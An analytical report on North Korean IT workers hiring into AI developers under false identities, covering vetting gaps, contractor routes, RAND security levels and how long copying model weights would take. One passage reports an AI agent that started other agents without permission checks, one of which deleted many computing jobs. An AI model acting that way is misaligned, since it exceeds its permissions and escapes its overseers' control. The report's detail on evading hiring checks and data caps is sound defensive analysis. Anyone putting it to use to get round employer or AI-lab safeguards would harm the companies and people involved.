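*Independent* means that passing one check does not make an applicant more likely to pass the next. Identity checks are seldom independent, because one good stolen identity can pass several. If a fifth of false applicants have an identity that passes all three checks, at least that fifth will get through, however good the checks are at catching everybody else. In the worst case, the same 30% pass every check, and the second and third checks catch nobody the first one missed.

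The table gives the usual result for three kinds of persona, based on the known cases.

| Check | Invented person | Stolen identity | Identity lent by its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check and E-Verify | Likely to fail | Passes | Passes |
| Close look at the identity card | May fail | May fail | Passes |
| Fingerprints | Needs a stand-in, may fail | Needs a stand-in, may fail | Passes |
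| Video interview | Passes with a good caller | Passes with a good caller | Passes with coaching |
| Delivery to the declared address | Needs a host there | Needs a host there | Passes |
| Laptop and login monitoring | Depends on the equipment | Depends on the equipment | Depends on the equipment |

After one database search, a second adds little, and checking the laptop is more useful. A laptop check can reveal a PiKVM, a device for controlling a computer remotely, even if the worker's false identity is perfect. Employers should therefore spread their effort across different kinds of evidence. The easiest improvement may be to close the gap between onboarding and the installation of monitoring software.

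### Identity in depth

In October 2026, the FBI recommended a version of this called *identity in depth*, after defence in depth, the computer security practice of putting several barriers behind one another. It combines layered detection and access controls with identity checks that continue throughout employment. The FBI advises employers to judge the overall probability of fraud from a person's behaviour instead of relying on simple rules that a worker can easily get around.

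Weak signs can add up to a strong suspicion. Suppose one in 100 of a company's remote employees is a North Korean IT worker, and a certain sign is ten times as common among them as among honest staff. An employee who shows that sign has about a 9% chance of being a North Korean IT worker. A second sign of the same strength raises the chance to about 50%, and a third raises it to about 91%. One sign justifies rechecking the employee's file, and all three justify a serious investigation.

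Warning signs need to be independent to count as separate evidence. An honest developer visiting family in China may use the Astrill VPN, log in at odd hours and appear to be in the wrong country, all because of the same trip. A change of bank account or an unexplained KVM device would be much stronger evidence of a false hire than a fourth oddity in the login records.

Evidence of a false hire is usually spread across departments. The FBI notes that North Korean IT workers change bank accounts, addresses and other identifiers unusually often, because platforms keep banning them. Payroll sees the new bank account, while IT sees the unfamiliar software. In HYPR's survey, 53% of the human resources executives said they were responsible for identity risk before an offer, and only 10% said the security department was, according to Coker. If the departments do not share what they see until something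 goes wrong, the company can have several weak signs of a false hire without suspecting one.

The FBI warns that aggressive controls against North Korean IT workers carry a high risk of false alarms that harm honest employees and exclude qualified applicants, because much of what these workers do looks like ordinary remote work. It recommends setting thresholds carefully, reviewing each case properly and adjusting the controls based on the results. Employers can learn from the results when they investigate staff, since evidence from a laptop often shows whether the suspicion was correct, but they almost never find out whether they were right to reject an applicant.

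## Would AI developers' checks on employees and contractors catch them?

*AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told investors in 2026 that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the statement, which comes from the filing Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public.

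The attempts very probably took place, because Anthropic reported them in its share filing as something that had already happened, and a company that invented such a fact would be misleading its investors. The risk section of a share filing is not always good evidence, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 94 of roughly 300 pages for its risks. Most of those warnings, however, concern things that might happen in the future.

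The quoted sentence does not mention North Korea or give a number. Some of the applicants may have been ordinary fraudsters, people secretly holding several jobs, or agents of another country. It would still be surprising if none were North Korean, since Gerut reports that nearly half of applications for remote IT jobs fit the pattern of North Korean IT workers.

### Known cases at AI companies

There appears to be no public case of a North Korean IT worker getting a job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. At least one got through at Amazon, but there is no sign that this worker accessed Amazon's AI models.

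The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has got in. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that few companies will talk about hiring these workers, because of embarrassment, legal uncertainty and reputational risk. Prosecutors also tend to leave out employers' names. For example, the workers in Christina Chapman's case got a job connected with a Silicon Valley technology company whose name is not public.

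Korea JoongAng Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* describes the clearest case at a smaller AI company. A San Francisco AI start-up hired a suspected North Korean who was using the stolen identity of a man in Texas. Four employees had conducted the interviews without recording them, and the company realised only later that several people had appeared as the same applicant. A day after the new hire started, the company received an alert that his internet address matched a laptop farm in New Mexico, and it fired him that day. The man in Texas then rang to ask why he had received a welcome package.

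The start-up's chief operating officer told this story without naming the company, so outsiders cannot check it. If it is accurate, the company was quick but also lucky, because somebody had already identified the farm. A new farm would not have been on any list. The welcome package would have exposed the fraud a little later, which suggests that mailing a letter to the address public records give for a new employee would be a cheap extra check, since it may reach the real person.

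IT workers have sought AI jobs at other kinds of company too. The applicant to the investigations firm Nisos wanted to be its lead AI architect. VPNCentral's *North Korean IT worker allegedly used stolen identity and AI-written resume* adds that this person used an internet phone number and IP addresses that probably belonged to the Astrill VPN. KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker for an internal AI team. These jobs mostly involve using AI models in other products, and applicants can qualify for them without knowing how to train a leading model.

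North Koreans have also used Anthropic's name to trick job seekers. CNN described a fake recruitment site they had built to look like the hiring platform Lever, with an invented product manager job related to Claude. Like the Contagious Interview campaign, this scheme targets applicants, so Anthropic's hiring checks could not stop it. The site is not evidence that the people behind it tried to get jobs at Anthropic.

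### What is public about the developers' checks

Most of the public information about the developers' own security dates from October and November 2026, after the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of bugging a meeting room. Constantin summarises a Financial Times article of 24 November, which cites one person familiar with OpenAI's plans and another familiar with Anthropic's. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal article but gets the arrested engineer's name and age wrong, so its other details may also be wrong.

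| Developer | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring | Company statement to the Financial Times |
| Anthropic | "Internal risk" staff from US intelligence, who watch its own employees | Financial Times, unnamed source |
| Anthropic | Several employees must authorise access to core datasets | Wall Street Journal, through The Korea Daily |
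| OpenAI | "Tented spaces", turnstiles, and meeting areas with different access rules | Financial Times, unnamed source |
| Meta | Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit | Financial Times, source not stated by Constantin |
| Google | Facade, an AI system that looks for suspicious activity and document access by employees | Wall Street Journal, through The Korea Daily |
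| Amazon | An AI model that screens job applications, with staff checking what it flags | Amazon's chief security officer |

Microsoft publishes advice for other employers about North Korean IT workers, but comparable accounts of how it checks its own staff, or of any checks at xAI, are hard to find.

Amazon's screening is the only measure in the table with enough public detail to compare with the workers' methods. Strict vetting at Anthropic could mean an ordinary background check, which a stolen identity passes, or long conversations with former colleagues, which would probably expose the fraud. OpenAI gave even less detail, telling the Financial Times only that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously.

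There appears to be no public outside audit of how well any of these companies vets its employees and contractors. Security certificates such as ISO 27001 cover staff screening, but an auditor who confirms that background checks took place has not tested whether a stolen identity would pass them.

The companies are hiring more people to deal with spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites data from the workforce data company Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. However, the companies have also grown, and the data do not show whether any of the new staff examine job applicants.

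Some of this spending is a response to a different kind of insider. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in late September 2026. OpenAI's staff found it about two days later. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. Prosecutors do not allege that he used a false identity, so if their accusations are true, OpenAI could have checked his identity thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

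The case is therefore a poor test of whether OpenAI would catch an IT worker, but it is more informative about the divided offices. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that Alfozan had no authority to use the conference room, which had no security camera when somebody installed the recorder. OpenAI told reporters that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

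Turnstiles and closed buildings don't stop a remote worker unless the company restricts its most sensitive work to those buildings. Google's Facade, software that looks for unusual access, could be more useful because an IT worker's activity passes through the same systems as everyone else's. But Google has used Facade since 2018, and prosecutors have since indicted a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, on charges of stealing AI trade secrets. Such software also has little to detect if a worker opens only the files the job requires.

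Training employees to recognise spies may not help much either. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, lists warning signs such as persistent questions about sensitive matters and a relationship that moves unusually fast. But the North Korean IT workers tend to ask little and get on with the work.

### Two applicants compared

Suppose a North Korean team tries to place two people at the same AI developer. One applies for a research job in the San Francisco office. A staffing firm offers the other as a remote programmer for a software project. Each uses the stolen identity of a real American with a clean record. The table assumes fairly typical hiring, and a particular company may do better or worse.

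| Stage | Office researcher | Remote programmer from a staffing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Getting considered | Published work, referrals, mutual acquaintances | A résumé and the firm's recommendation |
| Interviews | Several, some in person, partly about the applicant's own research | One or two video calls |
| Identity and right to work | Checked by the AI developer | Checked by the staffing firm |
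| Laptop | Collected at the office | Posted to a declared address, or supplied by the firm |
| Daily work | At a desk, among colleagues | Through a laptop farm |
| Monitoring | Company laptop and entry records | Company laptop if there is one, otherwise only login records |

The false researcher would have trouble from the start, because AI researchers often know each other's papers, supervisors and co-authors. If the team stole an established researcher's identity, the interviewers might have met the real one. If it stole the identity of somebody outside the field, it would have to invent publications, and anyone could check whether they exist.

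A referral also makes it harder for a fake worker to get hired if the employee who makes it has worked with the applicant. References that the applicant supplies are much less useful. Robin Kim, who was hiring an engineer for a photo-editing app, told the Korea JoongAng Daily that one suspected North Korean provided a former manager to vouch for him, and that the manager's accent was identical to the applicant's. Dan Stone of the networking company Icebreaker advises employers to ask people they already know and trust.

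The programmer faces none of this. Many good programmers have no public profile, and a company uses a staffing firm partly to avoid searching for candidates itself.

Demanding interviews help less than they used to. OpenAI found suspected IT workers using ChatGPT to complete coding assignments and answer live interview questions, and current models are far better at both than those available then. Questions about why an applicant's own experiment failed are harder to prepare for, although a model could help with those too. An in-person interview is a bigger obstacle, because the team would need a stand-in with a researcher's knowledge who was willing to come to San Francisco. Someone like that could earn a very good salary legitimately. For the programmer, a caller with good English may be enough.

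A stolen identity helps applicants for direct employment and for contract work equally when their documents are checked, but a different company may do the checking. When a staffing firm employs the programmer, the firm completes the I-9 form, and the AI developer may never compare the face on the ID card with the one on the video call. Both companies can be careful and still miss a substitution if each sees only half of the evidence.

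The biggest difference between the two cases is in-person attendance. A worker in Shenyang cannot come to an office in San Francisco, so somebody else would have to come in every day under the stolen name and either do the research or pass on work done by people abroad, without colleagues noticing. That would be very different from the operation in the court papers, and much more expensive.

Requiring office attendance gives less protection when researchers may work mostly from home, because it then helps only if somebody notices that one of them never comes in. A company that lets new staff start remotely while they move also gives a fake worker several weeks of access before anyone expects to meet them.

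A qualified American would pass every identity check and could then take the research job, come to the office, and secretly give a North Korean IT worker a share of the pay to do part of the work remotely. The Nisos cell used American facilitators in a similar way for remote jobs. This is probably rare, because a person who can get through a research interview has little reason to give up half of a large salary. The AI developer would be most likely to catch it by finding traces of remote control on the laptop.

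The laptop matters even more in the programmer's case. If the AI developer supplies it and monitors it from the first day, a KVM device or an unexpected VPN may reveal the worker, as happened at the companies that Huntress investigated. If the staffing firm supplies it, the AI developer sees little except logins, and a laptop farm makes those look normal. Placements through staffing firms can still fail, as one in the St. Louis case did because somebody in China had used the laptop.

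Removing a programmer supplied by a staffing firm is also less final than firing an employee. An employer can block a false hire's persona and warn its own recruiters, but a client that complains to a staffing firm may receive another programmer, possibly from the same team.

### Contractors and suppliers

Staffing firms are only one route into an AI developer, which also depends on people who write training examples, test models and make the software it uses. The table shows the usual arrangement for each group, although individual contracts differ.

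| Group | Who normally checks identity | Can somebody else do the work? | Typical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labellers | The labelling platform | Yes, with a borrowed or rented account | Prompts and answers, sometimes real users' conversations |
| Agency programmers | The staffing firm | Yes, as in other remote jobs | Code and internal tools for the project |
| Outside testers | Their own organisation, or the AI developer if they work alone | Less easily in a small team | Models before release, usually without the weights |
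| Suppliers' employees | The supplier | Yes, and the AI developer may not know their names | Whatever the supplier's product or service can reach |

#### Data-labelling platforms

Data-labelling platforms pay people to write and grade the examples that AI models learn from. One of the largest is Mercor, whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic and which says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about this work, follows Katya, a former journalist using a pseudonym. Mercor had her turn on her camera and answer questions from an AI interviewer called Melvin. Its job offer then required her to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

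As described, these checks are similar to those of many remote employers and have the same kinds of weaknesses. It is unclear whether Mercor compares the face in the interview with an identity document, or what its monitoring software looks for. If the software can detect remote-control programs, it would catch some IT workers, but a worker using their own computer doesn't need a laptop farm and only has to hide the computer's location.

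Mercor also hires quickly. It sent Katya her second offer on a Sunday evening and asked her to join an induction call 45 minutes after signing. This suggests that nobody planned to check her identity again, though Mercor may have relied on the background check from her first project.

Scale AI, another labelling company, uses biometric identity checks, which test a physical feature such as the face, on its Outlier platform. The owner of a rented account can still pass a check, so the platform has to repeat it at unpredictable times, which is more intrusive for honest workers. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* that the privacy group noyb has challenged the checks under European data protection law. If regulators agree, Scale may have to use weaker checks on its European workers.

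IT workers already rent accounts on freelance sites, but there seems to be no published figure for how often this happens on labelling platforms. The pay would make it worthwhile. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor promised at least $45 an hour, or about $7,800 a month at 40 hours a week. One account would not cover the $10,000 quota, but two might. But the work is unreliable. Mercor paused Katya's first project after two days and cancelled it a few days later.

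Late hours and a second employer, which might look suspicious in an ordinary employee, are useless as warning signs on AI training platforms because they are normal there. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes people with full-time jobs who do AI training in their spare time.

The work gives limited access. Katya's managers called the customer only "the client", so an IT worker would find it hard to target a particular AI developer. But her second project involved grading chatbot conversations that seemed to come from real users in Malaysia and Vietnam. A labeller can therefore see what an AI developer's customers have written without an account on the company's network.

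It is also unclear whether Mercor or its client asked for the background check and the monitoring. This matters because a platform with many clients may apply the strictest client's rules to all projects or only to that client's.

#### Staffing firms

A programmer hired through an agency usually gets more access to an AI developer's systems than a labeller does. In the worst case, the agency is part of the scheme, as McKenzie believes MageHire is. An honest agency can also miss a fake worker, and it has a reason not to check too carefully because it is paid only when it fills the job. IT workers have already tried this route at Amazon, an AI developer whose count of suspicious applications in 2025 included attempts through contractors.

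An AI developer can close much of the gap by treating agency staff like its own recruits. It can interview them on camera, see their documents, and issue and monitor their laptops. Its contract with the agency can also forbid subcontracting, require approval before one person replaces another, and allow the developer to inspect identity records. All of this takes time, however, and companies often use agencies because they need somebody quickly. It is not publicly clear how many AI developers insist on such terms, or check that agencies keep to them.

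#### Outside testers

AI developers also bring in outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour in models, often before release. Many of these testers work in small teams at specialist organisations and often publish under their own names, so an invented expert would probably attract attention. A developer that works with the same few organisations can also ask who will use each account, but it still relies on those organisations to have checked their own staff.

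Competitions and bug bounties, which pay strangers for finding flaws, are easier to enter under a false name. Many give contestants little more access than an ordinary user has. They also pay only contestants who find something, so a team with a monthly quota would probably prefer a salary.

#### Software suppliers

An AI developer has the least control over its suppliers' staff. If a North Korean IT worker joins the company that makes the developer's customer-support software, for example, the developer's recruiters never see the application. These workers often apply to software companies anyway. Stone told the Korea JoongAng Daily that small and medium-sized companies are especially vulnerable, since they often have no means of verifying applicants and hire on technical ability.

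A contract can require suppliers to screen their employees, but that normally means only a background check. An AI developer gains more by limiting what the supplier's product can access and by reviewing changes to its code, because these measures work whether or not the supplier knows who its programmers are.

### Why IT workers might apply anyway

A difficult interview does not deter a team that applies for almost every job, so AI developers should expect fake applicants even if nearly all of them fail.

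The reward for getting through is also high. The counterintelligence jobs that Ma describes mostly pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, and good engineers can earn similar sums. One such salary would be about 1.7 to 4.2 times a worker's quota. A company that is hiring quickly may also be tempted to let people start before it has finished checking them.

Even a low failure rate matters if there are enough attempts. At the rate Material Security found, about one in 90, an AI developer with 100 suspect applicants a year would see roughly one reach onboarding. The better AI developers may have a much lower rate, but they have not published their rates.

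AI developers are less attractive targets in other ways. The Nisos cell avoided cybersecurity jobs for fear of observant colleagues, and a similar cell might avoid AI research too. Thousands of remote jobs are easier, so a team that cares only about its quota has no particular reason to spend months on a difficult employer. That would change if its superiors asked for AI secrets.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have an advantage over most employers, because some of these IT workers use their models. The suspected workers whose accounts OpenAI banned had asked about getting around security software and sending a video signal from another device into a live call. They had also researched Tailscale, a program that links computers over a private network. OpenAI shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities. In principle, an AI developer could compare the false résumés it finds in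 banned accounts with its own job applications. There is no public sign that either company does this, and workers can avoid being caught this way by running a model on their own computer.

### How likely are the checks to work?

A North Korean IT worker using a stolen identity would very probably fail to get an office research job. The scheme relies on nobody meeting the worker in person, and an office researcher has to meet colleagues every day. This judgement can be fairly confident because it does not depend on the vetting that AI developers keep secret.

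AI developers would probably also catch most IT workers who applied directly for remote jobs, either during hiring or soon afterwards through signs on their company laptops. Confidence in this judgment is only moderate. Amazon's efforts to screen applicants are the most extensive publicly known among AI developers, and at least one worker still got through. A patient worker with a borrowed identity and a capable person hosting the laptop could go undetected for months.

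It would be unwise to assume that the checks catch fake programmers supplied by staffing firms. Their chance of being caught depends mainly on whether the AI developer sees their documents itself and controls their laptops. A developer that does both is about as likely to catch them as it is to catch fake remote employees. They have a good chance of getting in and staying if it does neither.

Data-labelling platforms look even easier to get into. An IT worker could probably get an account on one, and some may well have done so already, though no public case confirms it. Outside testing teams are a less likely route because most are small. The AI developer's own vetting would not catch an IT worker at a software supplier, because it does not cover the supplier's employees.

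## What a false hire at an AI developer could reach

If an AI developer hires a North Korean IT worker under somebody else's name, the worker's access depends mainly on the job. A contractor who repairs the billing page and an engineer who runs training jobs both have a company login, but the contractor may never have access to an AI model's weights.

The table lists four possible targets. AI developers do not publish which employees have access to what, so the middle column shows how such companies usually divide the work.

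| Target | Jobs that usually have access | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A few engineers who train, store and run models; some researchers, through restricted tools | Approval by a second person, temporary access, limits on outgoing data |
| Training code and methods | Most researchers and many engineers | Access by project, logging |
| Credentials (passwords, keys and login tokens) | Everybody has some; infrastructure engineers have the most powerful | Access that expires quickly, monitoring of logins |
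| Customer and staff data | Support, billing, safety review and human resources; some data labellers | Access by role, logging |

These controls work best with *least privilege*, the rule that an account should have access only to what its owner's job requires. At one organisation that Material Security examined, any employee could open hundreds of thousands of files containing Social Security numbers.

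### Access to the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words. The developer also loses control of the copy. Anthropic can ban an IT worker who uses Claude, but it could not stop anyone from running a stolen copy on their own machines.

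Most employees do not need to copy the weights, because they can send a model questions and read its answers, as customers do. Some researchers need full access to the weights because popular software for finding faults in a model or studying its inner workings requires it.

Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to end permanent, high-level access to model weights. Under the plan, an employee who needs access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Access would be temporary and as limited as possible. Anthropic also planned to set up fake weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone opened them.

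*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, names the ten security controls listed in Anthropic's Risk Report, a regular account of the dangers its models pose. Hardware keys and approved devices do little against a false hire, because the company issues both to new employees. Approval by a second person, separated networks and caps on outgoing data are more useful because they still work when the company is wrong about who an employee is, though a colleague may approve a plausible request without looking closely.

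Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. Outsiders therefore know that the controls exist but not how well they work.

Weights may also exist outside these protected systems. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. The speaker expected the practice to decline. If such a laptop were sent to a laptop farm, the company's server controls would not protect the weights on it.

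### RAND's five security levels

AI companies and researchers often describe the security of weights using a scale from SL1 to SL5, which comes from the RAND report. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, and sets out what a company would need to stop each of five increasingly capable kinds of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures concerning staff |
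|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Regular training and drills, but no protection against insiders |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Closer monitoring, occasional integrity tests, and reliability checks like those the US government uses |
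| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

Each of RAND's security levels (SLs) includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, and considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

The security level a company needs against an IT worker depends on whether the worker acts alone. A worker acting alone is an insider of the kind SL3 should stop. If the worker gives a state hacking team access, the company may need SL4.

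RAND's 38 methods include "candidate placement", in which a state trains people and helps them get sensitive jobs. Its examples include Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union. RAND describes the method as much more costly than recruiting an existing employee. The North Korean scheme is a cheaper version, in which teams apply for thousands of ordinary jobs and see which ones they get. Each attempt is less likely to give someone access to the model weights, but a state can afford far more of them.

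SL3's six-monthly screening would help against this scheme only if it checked again who is at the keyboard, because a stolen identity would pass another records search.

SL3 relies more on restricting access than on vetting. RAND suggests letting no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable.

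### Which insiders does Anthropic exclude?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, recommends industry-wide security roughly equal to SL4 on RAND's scale for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate AI research. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards named after its AI Safety Levels, but does not promise to reach the recommended level on its own.

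Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

The change matters here because a North Korean IT worker takes a state's orders from the first day, however poor their coding. The old wording would not have excluded an unskilled one, but the new wording appears to. Anthropic may have been thinking instead of genuine employees whom a foreign government recruits or blackmails.

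Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also uses "sophisticated" in an unusual sense. It describes an insider who has access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The term depends on the person's job rather than their skill, so an engineer with such a job would fall outside the standard even without any link to a state.

The August 2026 Risk Report keeps much of this exclusion. According to ai.rud.is, it excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. It is less clear whether Anthropic still excludes a state-directed employee who cannot reach the weights.

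The controls still apply to a false hire, who needs a second person's approval and faces caps on outgoing data. The exclusion means that Anthropic does not claim these measures would be enough. Yet it expects such people to try. Constantin reports that the company's share filing warns of false applicants and of state-backed actors who could put pressure on staff after they join.

Anthropic says that no leading AI developer can currently stop the excluded attackers. That is plausible, but Anthropic cannot see everything its competitors do, and the claim makes Anthropic's own gap look normal. Other developers write their own frameworks, which may not exclude the same insiders.

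For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends a far stricter standard, under which even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This is also a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It calls this goal "eyes on everything" and treats it as a public target, not a firm commitment.

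An incident in the Risk Report shows how far Anthropic was from that goal. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the deletion was a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. ai.rud.is reports that new controls would very likely have blocked the agents, but that monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computers. A false hire in one of those gaps could do a lot without leaving a record.

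### How long would copying take?

A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. One trillion parameters at one byte each fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A home connection that uploads 20 million bits per second would need about 4.6 days to send them.

The transfer could take less time. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, because models compressed that far still work fairly well. That would cut the transfer to 2.3 days. For some model designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, and transferring a compressed quarter would take about 14 hours.

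An ordinary home connection is therefore fast enough. The weights are protected because most staff cannot read them and because a company can cap how much data leaves the systems that store them. The table shows two of the RAND report's example caps applied to the same model.

| Route | Speed | Full copy | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home connection without a cap | 20 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 2.3 days |
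| Monthly allowance for one researcher | 1 gigabyte per month | 83 years | 42 years |
| Cap on a server that holds weights | 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years |
| Text on a recorded screen | 2,500 bytes per second | 13 years | 6 years |

The researcher's allowance protects well against one false hire but less well against a group. RAND suggests limiting it to perhaps 50 accounts, which together could remove a full copy in 20 months. Some of the experts considered caps in general extremely useful, while others thought they would not stop theft and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

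The last row covers the screen recordings that most IT workers have to make for their supervisors. The calculation assumes that the screen shows 5,000 characters of weights, at two characters per byte, and changes every second, day and night. The worker would also need permission to read the weights. Screen recording is therefore not a practical way to take a large model.

Recording the screen is a very good way for a false hire to take code. A 1,000-line program fills about 20 screens, and a worker may scroll through all of them in a few minutes as part of the job. Because the worker records on their own device, a cap on data leaving the company's servers would not count the recording.

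### Training code and methods

A developer's methods include the techniques, settings and design choices that make its models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these methods and finds them harder to protect than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few servers, while methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some methods fit into a few lines of code, and the paper warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal them.

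More jobs give access to information about how models are trained than to the model weights. A programmer from a staffing firm who maintains a dashboard for training runs might see the settings and results of hundreds of experiments without having access to the finished models.

The main defence is to divide the information so that few people know a whole method. Anthropic planned in 2024 to use several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, covering training techniques as well as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect restrictions on remote work at the highest levels of protection. These restrictions would do more against a laptop farm than most identity checks, but they would burden a company that hires researchers around the world.

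An AI developer's training methods can be worth a lot. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief who learned two years' worth of improvements could in theory train a comparable model with an eighth of the computing power. But at that pace a stolen method would soon be out of date, and North Korea would still need many advanced chips to train a leading model with it. It could try to sell the method instead, although there is no public evidence that it has tried to sell an AI developer's secrets.

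### Credentials

Every employee has credentials, and many engineers see other credentials at work, such as a key that lets one program use another. A key captured in a screen recording is much less useful to a thief if it expires within hours.

In April 2026, contractors for data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which they misused. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached weights or customer data. There is no sign that the contractors were North Korean or used false names.

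The incident shows that outsiders in low-level jobs can get more access than their employer intended. Anthropic was able to end the contractors' use of the model by cancelling the key, but a developer has no similar way to stop someone from using a copy of the weights.

### Customer and staff data

Customers send AI models contracts, source code, medical questions and private messages. Support staff may need to see some of this to solve a problem, and safety reviewers may need to see it to investigate misuse. Logs can show who opened a conversation, but reviewers open many conversations every day, so the logs of a reviewer who was stealing data by recording the screen would look normal.

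Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who now have zero-data-retention agreements. According to ai.rud.is, some attacks become visible only across many requests, including those that use a customer's stolen key. The records help Anthropic find such attacks, but they also give a dishonest insider more to read.

Anthropic also depends on other companies to vet a large workforce. About 50,000 people at outside vendors exchanged about 133 million messages with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates this gap from May 2025 to April 2026. The messages were the contractors' own test conversations, not leaked customer data. If one in 10,000 of these contractors had used a false identity, that would have been five people.

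Staff data is especially valuable to this scheme because personnel files contain the Social Security numbers, home addresses, bank details and copies of identity documents that an IT worker needs to build the next persona. Few software developers need these files for their jobs, so an employer can easily block their access.

### From a login to the weights

The IT workers' usual habits put an AI developer's code, methods and credentials at much greater risk than its weights. A worker who only does the job and records the screen will collect all three almost automatically. Taking the weights would require a job with unusual access, or help from people who can break into the systems that hold them. Some false hires copy files deliberately, as one did at the Californian defence contractor, but a few documents are far easier to remove than a terabyte of weights.

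A thief can reach a model's weights in several steps. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to them, even if more attacks must follow. It cites the breach of the US government's personnel office as an example. Hackers based in China got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor, and the breach affected tens of millions of security-clearance records.

A false hire could provide the same kind of start. Besides passwords, months of recordings might show which systems exist, how they connect and which employees approve requests. A hacking team normally has to discover this from outside and risk setting off alarms. RAND recommends that companies aiming for SL4 keep some security systems hidden from most employees, partly because they must assume that an attacker may know whatever an ordinary employee knows.

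This route is a serious possibility, but several steps could fail. The worker's supervisors would have to recognise the value of the recordings and pass them to a capable team. That team would have to get past the second approver, the separated networks and the caps on outgoing data. No public case shows North Korea doing this at an AI developer, and there is little public evidence of IT workers handing access to hackers anywhere. Public evidence would probably be scarce even if it had happened, because the break-in could come months after the worker left, and investigators might never connect the two.
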